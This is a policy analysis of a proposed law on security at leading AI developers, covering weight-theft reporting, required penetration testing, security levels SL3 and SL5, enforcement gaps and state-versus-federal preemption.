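Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to maintain a security programme that is robust to outsiders and insiders and "scaled to the consequences of compromise", describe it publicly in general terms, and give a government agency the details on request. They would also have to hire people regularly to attack their defences, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness these tests found and whether they had fixed them.

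Under Anthropic's plan, a developer would have to report any unauthorised exfiltration of weights within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt. Outside evaluators would see the unredacted risk reports and publish their opinion of the redactions. Evaluators who received models with weakened safeguards would need strong security of their own.

The plan is weaker on enforcement. It doesn't specify a security level, and its listed civil penalties are for failing to evaluate models, publish a framework or report incidents, not for poor security itself. Poor security also isn't one of the specific violations that would let the agency seek to block new models. A developer might be able to admit to weak defences without penalty, unless an evaluator concluded that its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

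RAND has outlined several ways to govern the security of leading AI developers. One keeps self-regulation but adds government help with standards, intelligence and technical expertise. That option would suit people who accept that companies need help but doubt that regulators know enough to set requirements.

Attackers are improving quickly with AI, so a law that lists particular controls can become outdated while companies are still working through the list. This problem applies less to a law that names the kinds of attackers a company must stop, as the EU's Code partly does, and requires realistic tests.

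Feasibility is a bigger problem at the higher levels. Since no developer claims to resist the most capable states, a law requiring SL5 now would either stop the training of leading models or go unenforced. SL3 is a more realistic minimum, because the reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. A law could require SL3 soon and announce a higher level for later, to give companies time to build for it.

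Other critics worry that a national rule would burden domestic developers while foreign ones continued to publish similar models. Companies in the United States also complain about having to follow different rules in each state. Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers who analysed the RAISE Act, see it as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws on catastrophic risk only if the federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposals.

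An agency with power over security could also abuse it, for example by finding fault with a company whose politics the government disliked. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court to impose a remedy, act only on specific violations, and treat equally capable models alike. These limits would slow the agency in an emergency, so the plan allows for temporary orders while a court considers the case.

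Anthropic has an interest in rules that resemble what it already does, and it can afford compliance costs that might hurt a smaller rival. The revenue and spending thresholds reduce that concern. Its proposal to require companies to report stolen weights deserves support whatever its motives, because the duty would cost an honest company very little until a theft occurs. California and New York could adopt it by deleting the injury condition from their laws, without first deciding what SL3 or SL5 should mean.
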